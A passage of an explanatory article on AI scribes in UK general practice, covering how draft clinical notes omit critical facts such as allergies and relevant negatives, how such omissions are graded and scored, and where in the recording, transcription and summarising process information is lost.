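# AI scribes in general practice: how critical information is left out of notes, and how to measure and oversee it

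## AI scribes in general practice and what the note is for

An AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note from it. It is also called an ambient scribe or, in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), ambient voice technology (AVT). "Ambient" means that the software runs in the background while the doctor talks to the patient as usual, with no dictation afterwards. In general practice the user is a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor whom most patients see first and who refers some of them to hospital. The software produces a draft note, which the GP is supposed to read, correct and approve. The version that then goes into the patient's record is the signed note.

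### What a GP's note is for

A GP consultation in the UK lasts ten to fifteen minutes, and often another GP, a nurse, a pharmacist or a hospital team deals with the patient next. Most of what they know about the conversation comes from the note.

Take an invented patient, Mr Hall, a 48-year-old warehouse worker with back pain. He hurt himself six days ago lifting a crate. The GP asks about numbness between the legs, trouble with his bladder or bowels, weakness in the legs, fever, weight loss and past cancer, and he says no to each. When they get to painkillers, Mr Hall mentions that ibuprofen once made him wheeze so badly that he went to hospital. His record has nothing about it. A good note might read:

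> Low back pain for 6 days since lifting a crate at work. Spreads to left buttock, not below. No saddle numbness, no bladder or bowel trouble, no leg weakness. No fever or weight loss, no past cancer.
>
> Allergy: ibuprofen caused wheeze, A&E 2023 (new information). Avoid NSAIDs.
>
> Examination: strength, sensation and reflexes normal in both legs.
>
> Impression: probably mechanical back pain, no sign of nerve compression.
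>
> Plan: codeine with paracetamol for 5 days, keep moving.
>
> Safety net: A&E the same day if numbness between the legs, difficulty passing urine or new leg weakness. Review in 3 weeks if no better.

The "no"s in the opening lines are relevant negatives, symptoms that Mr Hall does not have and that would change the diagnosis if he did. Numbness in the saddle area together with bladder trouble would suggest cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that can leave a patient permanently incontinent unless surgeons relieve it quickly. If he rings a week later with trouble passing urine, a duty doctor with this note knows that the symptom is new. Without the negatives, the doctor cannot tell whether it is new or whether he already had it and nobody asked.

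The allergy line matters most to whoever prescribes next. Naproxen, a common choice for back pain, is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen. If the pain continues and the practice refers Mr Hall to a physiotherapist, the referral letter will draw on the history, the examination and the treatment he has already tried. The next GP can also tell from the word "probably" how firmly the first one held the working diagnosis. One GP surveyed by Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, complained that AI notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice".

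The note also has a legal use. If Mr Hall develops cauda equina syndrome and sues, perhaps years later, the note will be the main evidence that the GP asked about the danger signs and gave safety-netting advice (what should bring him back, and how fast).

Writing the note may also help the GP to think. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* and warn that handing the writing to software might interfere with clinical decisions. Their evidence for the warning is thin, a set of short free-text survey answers, but the concern is reasonable.

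### From conversation to record

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists the functions these products perform. In a typical consultation, these functions come in the following order.

The GP starts the recording on a dedicated microphone or a device such as a smartphone. Some products clean up the audio by reducing background noise or cutting long silences and interruptions. The recording captures only sound, so it includes Mr Hall's normal reflexes only if the GP says them aloud.

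Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a word-for-word transcript. Some products label each speaker. NHS England cautions that results may vary with regional accents, speech impairments and English spoken as a second language.

Next, a large language model condenses the transcript. Large language models are programs that have learned from a very large body of text and generate new text in response to instructions. Ten minutes of talk at ordinary speed is well over a thousand words, and the note on Mr Hall has about a hundred, so the model has to leave a lot out. Some products copy passages directly from the transcript ("extractive" summaries), while others combine information from several places into new wording ("abstractive" summaries). Some products also add information from the patient's existing record.

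The summary has to fit a template, a set of headings such as history, examination, impression and plan. The language model often writes the summary and fits it to the template in a single pass. Many products let the GP change the headings or style, and can turn the same material into a referral letter or a letter to the patient.

The GP now reviews the draft. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before anything else is done with it. In Canada, too, physicians are legally accountable for the accuracy of their records, even when they use a third-party tool, according to the College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors*.

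The last step is to enter the approved note in the record. If the scribe connects to the practice's record system, the note transfers directly; otherwise the GP copies and pastes it, which NHS England regards as a source of error in itself. Derksen and colleagues surveyed current users in autumn 2025 and found that only 55% had a scribe integrated with their computer system.

### Scribes that transcribe, summarise or suggest

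Products differ in how far they go beyond the words spoken. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, contains nine worked examples. The simplest product gives the clinician only a transcript, which for Mr Hall would be the whole conversation written out. A summarising scribe produces something like the note above. Some scribes also suggest clinical codes, the standard labels that let a computer search records for, say, everyone with back pain. The coding product in the MHRA's example only matches codes to terms that someone said aloud.

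Other products offer "generated insights", meaning suggested diagnoses, follow-up or treatments. Such a scribe might suggest sciatica for Mr Hall although neither he nor the GP had raised it. The MHRA counts such a product as a medical device. Anyone checking a note for errors has to know which statements are summary and which are suggestions, because only the summary statements need to be traceable to the consultation.

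Some GPs use AI scribes for help with clinical decisions. Of 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used their scribe, 20 (9%) mentioned such help, for example with possible diagnoses or a cross-check of the management plan. Most (86%) described documentation and support during the consultation.

### How many GPs use them, and why

Estimates of how many UK GPs use an AI scribe vary a good deal. In August 2025 Blease, Kharko and colleagues found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one. Between 11 September and 7 October Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one (43% after weighting for sex and role), and another 23% had used one and stopped. Use cannot plausibly have tripled in a month. Blease and Kharko's team recruited through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors, and Derksen's team through a market research company, and neither sample was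 random. Although 73% of the GPs in the Derksen survey were under 45, age does not explain the gap, because the older GPs in the same survey were about as likely to have used a scribe. Self-selection may explain more of it. A patient representative who reviewed the Derksen questionnaire worried that it would attract GPs who liked the technology.

The newest UK figure, from January 2026, also comes from Doctors.net.uk. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 of 1,004 GPs (21%) used AI to write notes in real time during consultations. About one in five looks like the safer estimate for the start of 2026.

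Australian estimates of use also differ. Wisbey (2025), in *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*, reported that polls by newsGP, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, put use at 22% in August 2024 and 40% in November 2025. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* puts active, routine use closer to 20% than 40%. It draws on a May 2026 survey that asked doctors whether they personally used a scribe for consulting. Broader wording can also count colleagues' use and free trials.

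The College of Family Physicians of Canada cites figures showing that 9% of family physicians used AI scribes in 2024 and 28% of physicians of all kinds did in a 2026 survey. These figures cover different groups, so they do not establish a trend. Canada Health Infoway (2026), the federally funded digital health agency, provides firmer evidence of growth. It has been giving primary care clinicians free one-year scribe licences. Between June 2025 and February 2026, 12,019 clinicians enrolled, and by the end of that period more than 7,400 were using a scribe at least ten times a month.

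GPs use AI scribes to type less and lighten their mental load, but the measured time savings are modest. A randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), followed 238 US outpatient physicians in 14 specialties from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians using the Nabla scribe cut the time they spent in notes by 9.5% relative to a control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both groups reported some relief from burnout, though the investigators say larger studies need to confirm this. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so heavier use could have a different effect.

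GPs' own reports are more positive. Of the 141 users in the August 2025 survey by Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 80% said they spent less time on documentation and 70% reported a lower cognitive load. After six months, clinicians in the Canadian programme estimated that they saved 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly an hour outside them. GPs in focus groups for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* said they used the time they saved mainly to rest and work less overtime, whereas policymakers had hoped for more appointments.

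### Four ways a draft note can be wrong

| Error | What it means | Example from a draft note on Mr Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A fact that the consultation established and the note does not record | The wheeze after ibuprofen appears nowhere |
| Hallucination | Content that nothing in the consultation supports | "Advised two weeks off work", which nobody discussed |
| Wrong fact | Something from the consultation, recorded incorrectly | "Reports difficulty passing urine", when he said he had none |
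| Misplaced text | Correct content under the wrong heading or attached to the wrong person | The ibuprofen reaction sits under "Social history" |

The categories overlap. Derksen and colleagues mention clinicians' reports of scribes confusing "did" with "did not". Leaving one small word out of Mr Hall's answer about his bladder would put an alarming error in the note. The ibuprofen reaction is in the note, under "Social history", but a prescriber who looks only for an allergy heading will not find it.

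The College of Family Physicians of Canada names omission as the most likely of these errors. Omissions are also hard to spot. If the note contains the false statement that Mr Hall has difficulty passing urine, the GP can see it and react. If the ibuprofen reaction is missing, the GP has to remember the remark unprompted, perhaps with the next patient already waiting.

Much of what a scribe leaves out doesn't belong in the note. Mr Hall may have spent a minute talking about the traffic and another about a supervisor who makes him lift crates alone. The traffic can be left out, but it is harder to decide whether to include the supervisor, because the next GP may want to know why Mr Hall's back keeps getting worse.

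## Deciding which missing facts are critical

Suppose an auditor counts an omission whenever the note leaves out something Mr Hall or the GP said. Leaving out the ibuprofen reaction then counts as one error, the same as leaving out the traffic or the supervisor. Even a good note scores badly, because it leaves out most of the conversation.

Counting only clinical facts helps, but lists of clinical facts vary in length. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of test notes from which they had removed known facts. They work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, and had no outside funding. They had a language model list the facts that a complete note of each consultation would need. The model's lists averaged 42.4 facts, compared with 24.1 for lists written by humans. The same notes would show more omissions if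 marked against the longer lists. The team then kept only "core" facts, those without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. This reduced the averages to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on where the consultations came from.

### A working definition

A critical omission is a missing fact that meets three conditions:

1. The consultation established the fact.
2. The note does not record it where a reader would look for it.
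3. Its absence could plausibly change what a later clinician does, or put the patient at risk.

If the fact is missing but its absence would change nothing, it is an ordinary omission.

Deciding what a consultation established requires care, because people hesitate and correct themselves. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of three commercial scribes, describes a clinician who proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. The consultation established the brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. Where an answer is garbled or contradictory, the auditor should leave it uncertain. If the GP never asked Mr Hall about his bladder, a note that doesn't mention it is not missing an established fact, however poor the consultation was. If the GP tested his reflexes in silence, the examination established that they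 were normal, but an auditor with only the transcript cannot know that.

A note can also mention a topic but leave out the critical fact. The checking instructions in the benchmark paper include a warning about this kind of "vague shell", for instance "bloods requested" with no mention of the suspected condition. A duty doctor who read "safety-netting advice given" would know that some conversation took place, but not which symptoms should send Mr Hall to A&E the same day. The note does not have to repeat his words, though. The same instructions allow paraphrase, standard abbreviations and a single entry for something he said three times.

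### Grading by consequence

Graders need a written standard for judging whether an error would change care, and Fox and colleagues print theirs in full. Graders apply its tests in a fixed order. An error is critical if it would plausibly lead a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, to do something different. It is also critical if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk for later. An error that does none of these things but materially weakens the note as a record is supporting, and any other error is peripheral. A grader who is torn between two grades chooses the lower one.

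| Grade | Examples in the rubric | If missing from the note on Mr Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A drug allergy, the working diagnosis, red-flag safety-netting, a negative that justifies the treatment | The wheeze after ibuprofen |
| Supporting | Detail about onset that does not decide the plan, or a patient's occupation where no immediate action depends on it | The supervisor who makes him lift alone |
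| Peripheral | Small talk, administrative closing remarks | The traffic |

Graders judge an error in the note by its consequence, regardless of how dramatic the topic is. A dull line about an allergy can be critical, while a symptom that cleared up by itself can be peripheral even if it was described vividly.

The grade depends on the consultation as well as on the kind of fact. If the GP had agreed that Mr Hall could go back to work on the condition that nobody made him lift alone, the supervisor would be part of the plan, and leaving the supervisor out of the note would be critical.

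### Turning severity into a number

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, put a number on severity. They work at the University of the West of England and NHS England, and they gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Four doctors independently rated every error from 1 to 5: not relevant, negligible, somewhat relevant, very relevant (it could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment) and fatal. The average of the four ratings is the error's weight, *w*. The team then calculated two versions of what they call the Impact Score:

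- Linear: score = *w*
- Exponential: score = e^*w* − e, where e is about 2.718

An error's exponential score is e raised to the power of its weight, minus e, so an irrelevant error, with a weight of 1, scores zero. Weights of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give scores of 4.67, 17.4, 51.9 and 146. A note's total is the sum of its errors' scores.

Suppose two draft notes on Mr Hall each omit four facts. Both leave out what he was lifting, the hot-water bottle he tried and the advice to keep moving. Note A also leaves out the length of his shifts, and Note B leaves out the ibuprofen reaction. The doctors rate the reaction 5 and each of the other missing facts 2.

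| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 4 | 4 |
| Weights | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 5 |
| Linear total | 8 | 11 |
| Exponential total | 18.7 | 160 |

Both notes have the same number of omissions, so a plain count doesn't distinguish them. The linear total is about 40% higher for Note B, which seems far too little for an error that could kill the patient. Five irrelevant omissions would add as much to a linear total as one fatal omission. The exponential total for Note B is more than eight times that for Note A, which is closer to how a clinician would compare them. But nearly all of Note B's exponential total comes from one rating. If the doctors had settled on a rating of 4 for the ibuprofen reaction, that total would have been 66.

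Averaging the ratings before calculating the score also reduces the effect of a single doctor's high rating. If one doctor rates an error 5 and the other three rate it 3, the weight is 3.5 and the exponential score is 30. Calculating a score for each doctor and then averaging would give 49. The weight of 3.5 is also below 4, the study's threshold for a high-severity error. The four separate ratings are therefore worth keeping.

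How steeply the weights rise with severity is a judgement. Draper and colleagues acknowledge that exponential weighting is uncommon in medicine, but defend it by arguing that harm rises steeply with severity. In one of their own scores, Fox and colleagues give critical, supporting and peripheral facts weights of 4, 2 and 1, which they call an indicative guess. The Impact Score has no validated threshold, so nobody can say that 160 is unsafe or that 18.7 is acceptable. It also leaves out how likely each error is, which a full risk assessment would need.

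In the seven-scribe study, only 5.3% of omissions had a weight of 4 or more, but omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of all errors at that level. The Impact Score seems most useful for comparing products that the same doctors have rated on the same consultations. A practice judging a single product learns more from a list of its critical omissions.

### How far graders agree

Without a written rubric, agreement is poor. Fox and colleagues had two generations of the same language model grade 171 points at which a scribe could plausibly go wrong. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, which sounds tolerable. But two graders who both use one grade most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

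kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the graders agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. For these two models it was 0.177, which implies they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance. They also differed in a consistent direction, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 items that the other graded as supporting.

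With the rubric, two models from different developers reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 items. This comparison overstates the rubric's effect, because the models and the items also changed. On the original, harder matching task, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement. The rubric also raised grades. One model graded 64% of 472 items as critical with it and 51% without it. Models can agree on the wrong grade, so the clinicians' gradings matter more than agreement between models.

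A physician on the research team regraded 20 benchmark facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician's grade matched the models' grade for 14 facts and was one grade away for the other six. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.63. Most of the disagreement came from the seven facts that the models had called critical, of which the physician kept three as critical and lowered four to supporting.

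The same physician was much less convinced by the grades from checking software that the team had built. Grading blind, the physician called only one of ten facts critical that the software had graded critical and reported as missing from notes. After reading the software's reasoning, the physician accepted six as critical and graded the other four supporting. One of the revised grades was for a cough, which looked minor until the physician connected it with calf findings that suggested a blood clot in the lung.

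The physician had graded 24 facts, each with a full transcript, in under eight minutes, or about 20 seconds per fact. Working this fast probably lowered the first figure, and seeing the software's arguments may have raised the second.

The companion study of three scribes added a clinician from outside the team, who regraded 12 errors from the scribes' notes. Nine of the clinician's grades matched those that models had assigned using the rubric, and three were one grade lower. The team's physician regraded 20 different errors, matching the models on 16 and going one grade higher on four. In total, 25 of the 32 grades matched (78%), and Fox and colleagues conclude that the rubric's grades can be reproduced to within one grade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 77% of all the graded errors in that study were critical, so a clinician who wrote "critical" every time could expect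 to match about as often.

Clinicians can disagree even about whether a note contains an error. In a study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. A count of critical omissions therefore means little unless it is reported with the rubric and the names of the graders. A difference of one grade between two careful graders is normal.

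### Hard cases

The ibuprofen reaction under "Social history" is the simplest of the awkward cases. Published methods differ on whether it counts as an omission. One widely used annotation scheme counts a fact in the wrong section as missing from the right one, while Fox and colleagues, in their study of three scribes, accepted a fact that appeared anywhere in the note. They know of no published audit that has measured how much this choice changes the count. Some indication comes from a sample of 40 suspected omissions that their AI reviewers had rejected, 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The count also depends on how strict the reviewers are told to be. When told to reject any suspected error they defensibly could, the AI reviewers upheld 4.3% of the reports of text under the wrong heading. One of the same models upheld 88.5% of them when told to keep whatever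 a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

The working definition depends on where a reader would look, so the misplaced reaction counts as a critical omission. A misplaced remark about Mr Hall's shifts would hardly matter. The auditor should still label both as misplaced text so that anyone can calculate the total with or without them.

Repetition is a bigger problem because it is common. In the benchmark's clean notes, 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) appeared more than once. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact from a note completely, 44% of attempts failed the checks, often because some trace of the fact remained. In 61 notes, they removed a fact's main statement but a full restatement remained, and in 55 of those it was under a different heading, most often in the assessment or plan. A clinician would probably find the restatement when reading the whole note, but might miss it when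 reading only one section.

Auditors can consider how much of the fact survives elsewhere in the note. Suppose Mr Hall's note loses the allergy line but the plan still says "Avoid NSAIDs". A prescriber who reads the plan will not give him naproxen this month. A year later, nobody can tell from those two words whether ibuprofen upset his stomach or put him in hospital unable to breathe properly. Losing the reaction is a critical omission. If the plan said "Avoid NSAIDs, wheeze and A&E after ibuprofen in 2023", the whole fact would still be in the note, and the auditor should treat it as misplaced.

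When the scribe drops the "no" from Mr Hall's answer about his bladder, the note states the opposite of what he said. The scribe has omitted a word, but the reader sees a false statement, so it makes more sense to count the error once, as a wrong fact. The same severity questions apply, and this error is clearly critical because it could send Mr Hall for an emergency surgical assessment he does not need.

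Relevant negatives are harder to grade. Under the rubric, a missing negative is critical if it justifies the treatment, as when a patient with chest pain denies the symptoms of heart disease and the GP treats a strained muscle. Mr Hall's answers about numbness and his bladder are critical because they are the reason he went home with painkillers. Graders still disagree about normal findings. The team's physician graded normal pulses as supporting, called the decision very borderline, and said that absent pulses would have been critical. On another item, the physician thought it critical to record that someone had asked about a group of symptoms, but saw no need to list each one. That would not be enough for Mr Hall, because a duty doctor who reads "no red flags" cannot tell whether anyone asked about his bladder.

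Finally, a patient may ask the GP to keep something off the record. Say Mr Hall says he has been drinking heavily since his divorce and asks the GP not to write it down. The GP is about to prescribe codeine, which is dangerous with alcohol, so the fact meets all three conditions for a critical omission. But if the GP agrees to leave it out, the omission is a clinical decision, good or bad, and not an error by the scribe.

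Research offers little guidance here. A University of Edinburgh review of 27 articles about introducing AI scribes found that patient disclosure had received far less attention than accuracy or time saved (reported in Medical Economics, 2026). One pilot study has suitable categories. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to report "accidental omissions" and, separately, "accidental inclusions" in draft notes of their own consultations. If the scribe writes down the drinking after the GP has agreed to leave it out, that is an accidental inclusion. An auditor who has only the transcript and the note can see Mr Hall's request, but may have to ask the GP what they decided before counting the omission as an error.

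## Finding where in the process information is lost

The ibuprofen reaction could go missing from Mr Hall's note in several ways. He might hand the GP a hospital letter about it that neither of them reads aloud. He might mention it while the GP is talking, so that the speech recognition software drops the words. Or the words might reach the transcript, but the language model might leave them out of the note. The note would look the same in all three cases, but a better microphone would prevent only the second loss, and a better template only the third.

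### Never said aloud

A sound recording misses what the GP sees, feels or reads unless someone says it aloud. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that doctors have to narrate the physical examination, which at first feels "a little weird".

In the University of Edinburgh review mentioned earlier, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell conclude that scribes can also miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state. The transcript doesn't record silences, which may mean discomfort, and speech recognition often garbles or drops sounds such as "um" and "uh-huh". If the GP asks Mr Hall how things are at home and he looks at the floor for five seconds before saying "fine", the transcript records only that he said "fine".

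Seuren and colleagues explain how this loss happens but not how often it matters. Only 13 of the 27 articles they reviewed were empirical studies, and they acknowledge that their analysis of risks is based largely on editorials and opinion pieces. They also warn that patients who know software is recording them may keep quiet about drug use, domestic abuse or mental illness. An audit of notes cannot detect that loss, because the GP never learns the information either.

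The evidence on medicine boxes is much better. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had ten Australian pharmacists act out 110 medication histories, which are interviews to establish everything a patient takes. They filmed the interviews with smart glasses. They used ten of them to refine their instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, and tested it on the other 100, once with the video and once with the sound alone.

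| | With video | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Medicine name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Dosing directions correct | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it correct | 99% | 99% |
| All 2,160 details correct | 98% | 81% |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |

Video removed almost all the omissions. It helped most with a medicine's strength and form, which are printed on the box but people rarely read out. It did not help with the reason for taking the medicine, which people do talk about.

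These figures probably overstate what a camera would add in general practice. Every simulated patient had the boxes to hand, with fresh labels and good lighting, but many real patients bring nothing. The team also refined its instructions using video, and the sound-only version might have improved with the same refinement. There were still 36 wrong entries with video, compared with 52 without, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the 36 recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

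A GP with an ordinary scribe can recover much of this by saying it aloud, for example "so that's naproxen, 250 milligrams" or "reflexes normal on both sides". Some observations are awkward to say in front of the patient, such as a suspicion that a bruise doesn't fit the story. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), a summary for clinicians of the Edinburgh review, advises them to add their own observations to each draft. It also suggests offering to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics and writing that part by hand. Menz's team suggests exploring still images for practices that would rather not film whole appointments, according to ACS's *Would you let AI watch your doctor's appointment*.

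Medical Protection, an organisation that advises doctors on legal matters, states in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* that the doctor's responsibility for the note also covers these gaps.

### Lost in the transcript

Speech recognition software drops words more often than it adds them. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) studied 12 practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. They compared a physician's word-for-word transcripts with those that NotebookLM, a general-purpose Google tool, produced in May and June 2025. In an average consultation of 2,226 words, NotebookLM dropped 51 words, replaced 22 and added 9. The error rate was low, but about 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning of a word or phrase.

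NotebookLM dropped or replaced 7.2% of the patient's words, compared with 1.9% of the student's. About a fifth of all word errors occurred where two people spoke at once. Medical terms accounted for only 15% of word errors but 42% of the errors that changed the meaning. Giving the model the likely terms in advance did not help. Errors decreased but did not disappear when pairs of people re-read six of the conversations close to a microphone in a quiet room, without talking over each other.

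Short answers are especially likely to be lost. A scoping review of speech recognition in clinical documentation, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reports failures on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. These failures barely affect the overall error rate because such cues make up so few of the words, but relevant negatives depend on them. If Mr Hall answers the question about his bladder with a grunt that the GP takes as "no", the transcript may contain the question and no answer.

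#### Noise and extra voices

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six scribes that Canadian primary care clinicians use on four recorded consultations, with typing, office sounds, interruptions and third speakers added. The scribes performed well with noise but less well with interruptions and extra speakers. But in a US Veterans Health Administration study, scribes performed especially poorly with background noise, including in a simulated back-pain case, and when clinicians wore masks, The Hospitalist reported.

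When several people are in the room, the software may also attribute a fact to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. The same mistake can cause an omission. If Mr Hall's wife mentions his wheeze after ibuprofen, the scribe might attribute the reaction to her and leave it out of his note.

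Information can also be lost when a consultation goes through an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors, and played recordings of the consultations to two scribes in August 2025. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Nine of the 20 errors were omissions by the interpreter, and the scribes carried over six and seven of these (four and six on a stricter definition).

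A scribe that processes both languages can sometimes record a fact that the interpreter omits. In one scene, a parent says in Spanish that a child wheezes, and the interpreter leaves it out. The scribe with explicit Spanish support still recorded the wheeze, but the other did not. There were so few scripted errors that the percentages matter less than the finding that a note can match the English conversation and still miss what the patient said.

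#### Personality, accent and speech impairment

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested whether the way people speak affects a scribe's errors. They ran the experiments on a single product between January and September 2025, in the simulated GP surgery in Bristol where some of them had earlier compared seven scribes.

Actors performed four scenarios (diarrhoea, sleep apnoea, work stress and headache) in five personality styles, making 20 consultations. Notes for the extraverted patients had a median of 3.5 errors, compared with 1.5 for the conscientious patients and 2.0 for the agreeable ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each median comes from only four notes, and a test this small could easily miss a real difference of one or two errors.

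In the accent experiment, the team kept the wording constant by turning checked transcripts of five consultations into scripts. Synthetic voices read them in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents, with either the patient or the doctor having the accent and the other having a neutral synthetic voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's part. Across 70 consultations, total errors did not differ significantly with the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98); chance alone would usually produce differences at least as large. Most of the errors were omissions, and the medians were highest, at 3 per note, for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents.

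This doesn't settle the question, because synthetic voices taking turns to read a script do not mumble or interrupt, and each accented voice read only five consultations. *Accents Still Confuse AI*, a study of two widely used speech recognition models, found significantly more transcription errors for non-native English speakers than for native ones. Both findings may be right. A patient with back pain mentions it many times, so the note can still be right when several words are transcribed wrongly, and Ha and colleagues saw excellent notes based on imperfect transcripts. The ibuprofen reaction comes up only once, so a single error could keep it out of the note. A practice that wants to know how its scribe handles local accents should therefore test facts that the patient mentions only once.

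*Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test*, a summary of the study, explains that the team used public recordings of people with five kinds of speech impairment and checked only the transcripts, because the recordings were not medical conversations. Recognition was close to perfect for speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It was much worse (p < 0.001) for those with a phonological impairment, who replace or leave out speech sounds in regular patterns, and articulation disorders also caused substantial errors. These results don't show how many facts a note would lose, but a GP who sees a garbled transcript should stop relying on the scribe for that patient.

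For most patients, the easiest protection is probably for the GP to repeat important answers aloud, for example, "No trouble passing urine, good." This turns a grunt into words and repeats the fact in a voice the software may transcribe better. Nolan and Burke's figures for patients and students suggest this, though they did not test the technique. Moving the microphone closer to the patient and asking relatives to speak one at a time should also help.

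### In the transcript but not in the note

A good transcript does not guarantee a good note. Ha and colleagues found weaker notes based on sound transcripts, as well as the reverse.

Some of the loss comes from the length of the note. In the 2025 comparison of seven scribes, Draper and colleagues found that each product wrote notes of similar length whatever the consultation. An 11-minute consultation about diarrhoea got roughly as many words as a 5-minute one about headaches, so the scribe had to leave out more of it. The missing details included family history, smoking and medication. Asking for longer notes may not help much, though, because length did not correlate significantly with either the total number of errors or the number of serious ones across the products.

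Unclear consultations also seem harder to summarise. The median note had five errors in the rash scenario, where the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis and wanted more tests, and none in the headache scenario, where the diagnosis and plan were clear. This is only a hint, since the scenarios may differ in other ways, but it matters because diagnostic uncertainty is common in general practice. The team also suspects that confusing answers cause problems, such as one patient's "no, no, no, no, yes".

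Templates influence which facts the model includes in the note. If a template has no heading for allergies, the model has to put the ibuprofen reaction somewhere else or leave it out. Notes made with one commercial product's templates tended to omit the diagnosis.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much instructions can affect the notes a language model writes. The team, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, had language models write notes from transcripts of 45 rehabilitation sessions at a single site. One set of instructions asked for a narrative note suited to therapy. The other came from primary care and included two sample notes with headings such as "physical exam". The team measured recall, the share of statements in the therapist's own note that also appeared in the draft.

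| Recall with the model Qwen2.5-72B | Therapy instructions | Primary-care instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation sessions | 27.1% | 20.5% |
| Simulated, mostly primary-care consultations | 76.8% | 78.4% |

The model and the transcripts stayed the same, so the instructions must have caused the rehabilitation notes to lose statements. The two sets of instructions differed in more than their headings, and the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible. It does suggest that a template can work well for one kind of consultation and badly for another, so a practice might check its usual template separately on, say, mental health reviews and medication reviews.

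The summary can also leave out the patient's own account of the illness. Seuren and colleagues argue that AI summaries put clinical information ahead of patients' stories and values. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, treats this as a hypothesis to test, not an established harm, which seems right given the current evidence. Testing it in Mr Hall's case would mean checking whether the note still explains why he keeps hurting his back.

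If a type of fact is repeatedly lost at this stage, the practice can add a heading for it or ask for it explicitly in the template. It should then run old transcripts through the new template to check that the notes include those facts and that nothing else has been lost.

### In the clinician's note but not in the draft

Some auditors compare the draft with a note that the clinician wrote independently. A fact that appears only in the clinician's note looks like the scribe's omission. But the clinician may have seen it, measured it or read it in the patient's record, in which case no summary of the conversation could have included it. Hossain and colleagues separated these cases as follows:

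1. They had software split each therapist's note into single claims, such as how far the patient walked. The 45 notes contained 862 claims.
2. Five language models acted as judges. Each read the full transcript and one claim at a time, and answered yes or no to whether the transcript supported the claim.
3. A claim counted as "in-transcript" if at least three judges answered yes, and otherwise as "beyond-transcript".
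4. The team calculated the draft's recall separately for the two groups.

Of the 862 claims, 475 (55%) were not in the transcript. This makes sense in rehabilitation, because therapists watch how a patient walks and how much help they need, and nobody says most of it aloud.

The strongest of the three models in this part of the study, Qwen3-235B, produced these results:

| | Claims in therapists' notes | Recall in the draft | Claims missing from the draft (approximate) |
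|---|---|---|---|
| In-transcript | 387 | 64.1% | 139 |
| Beyond-transcript | 475 | 17.3% | 393 |

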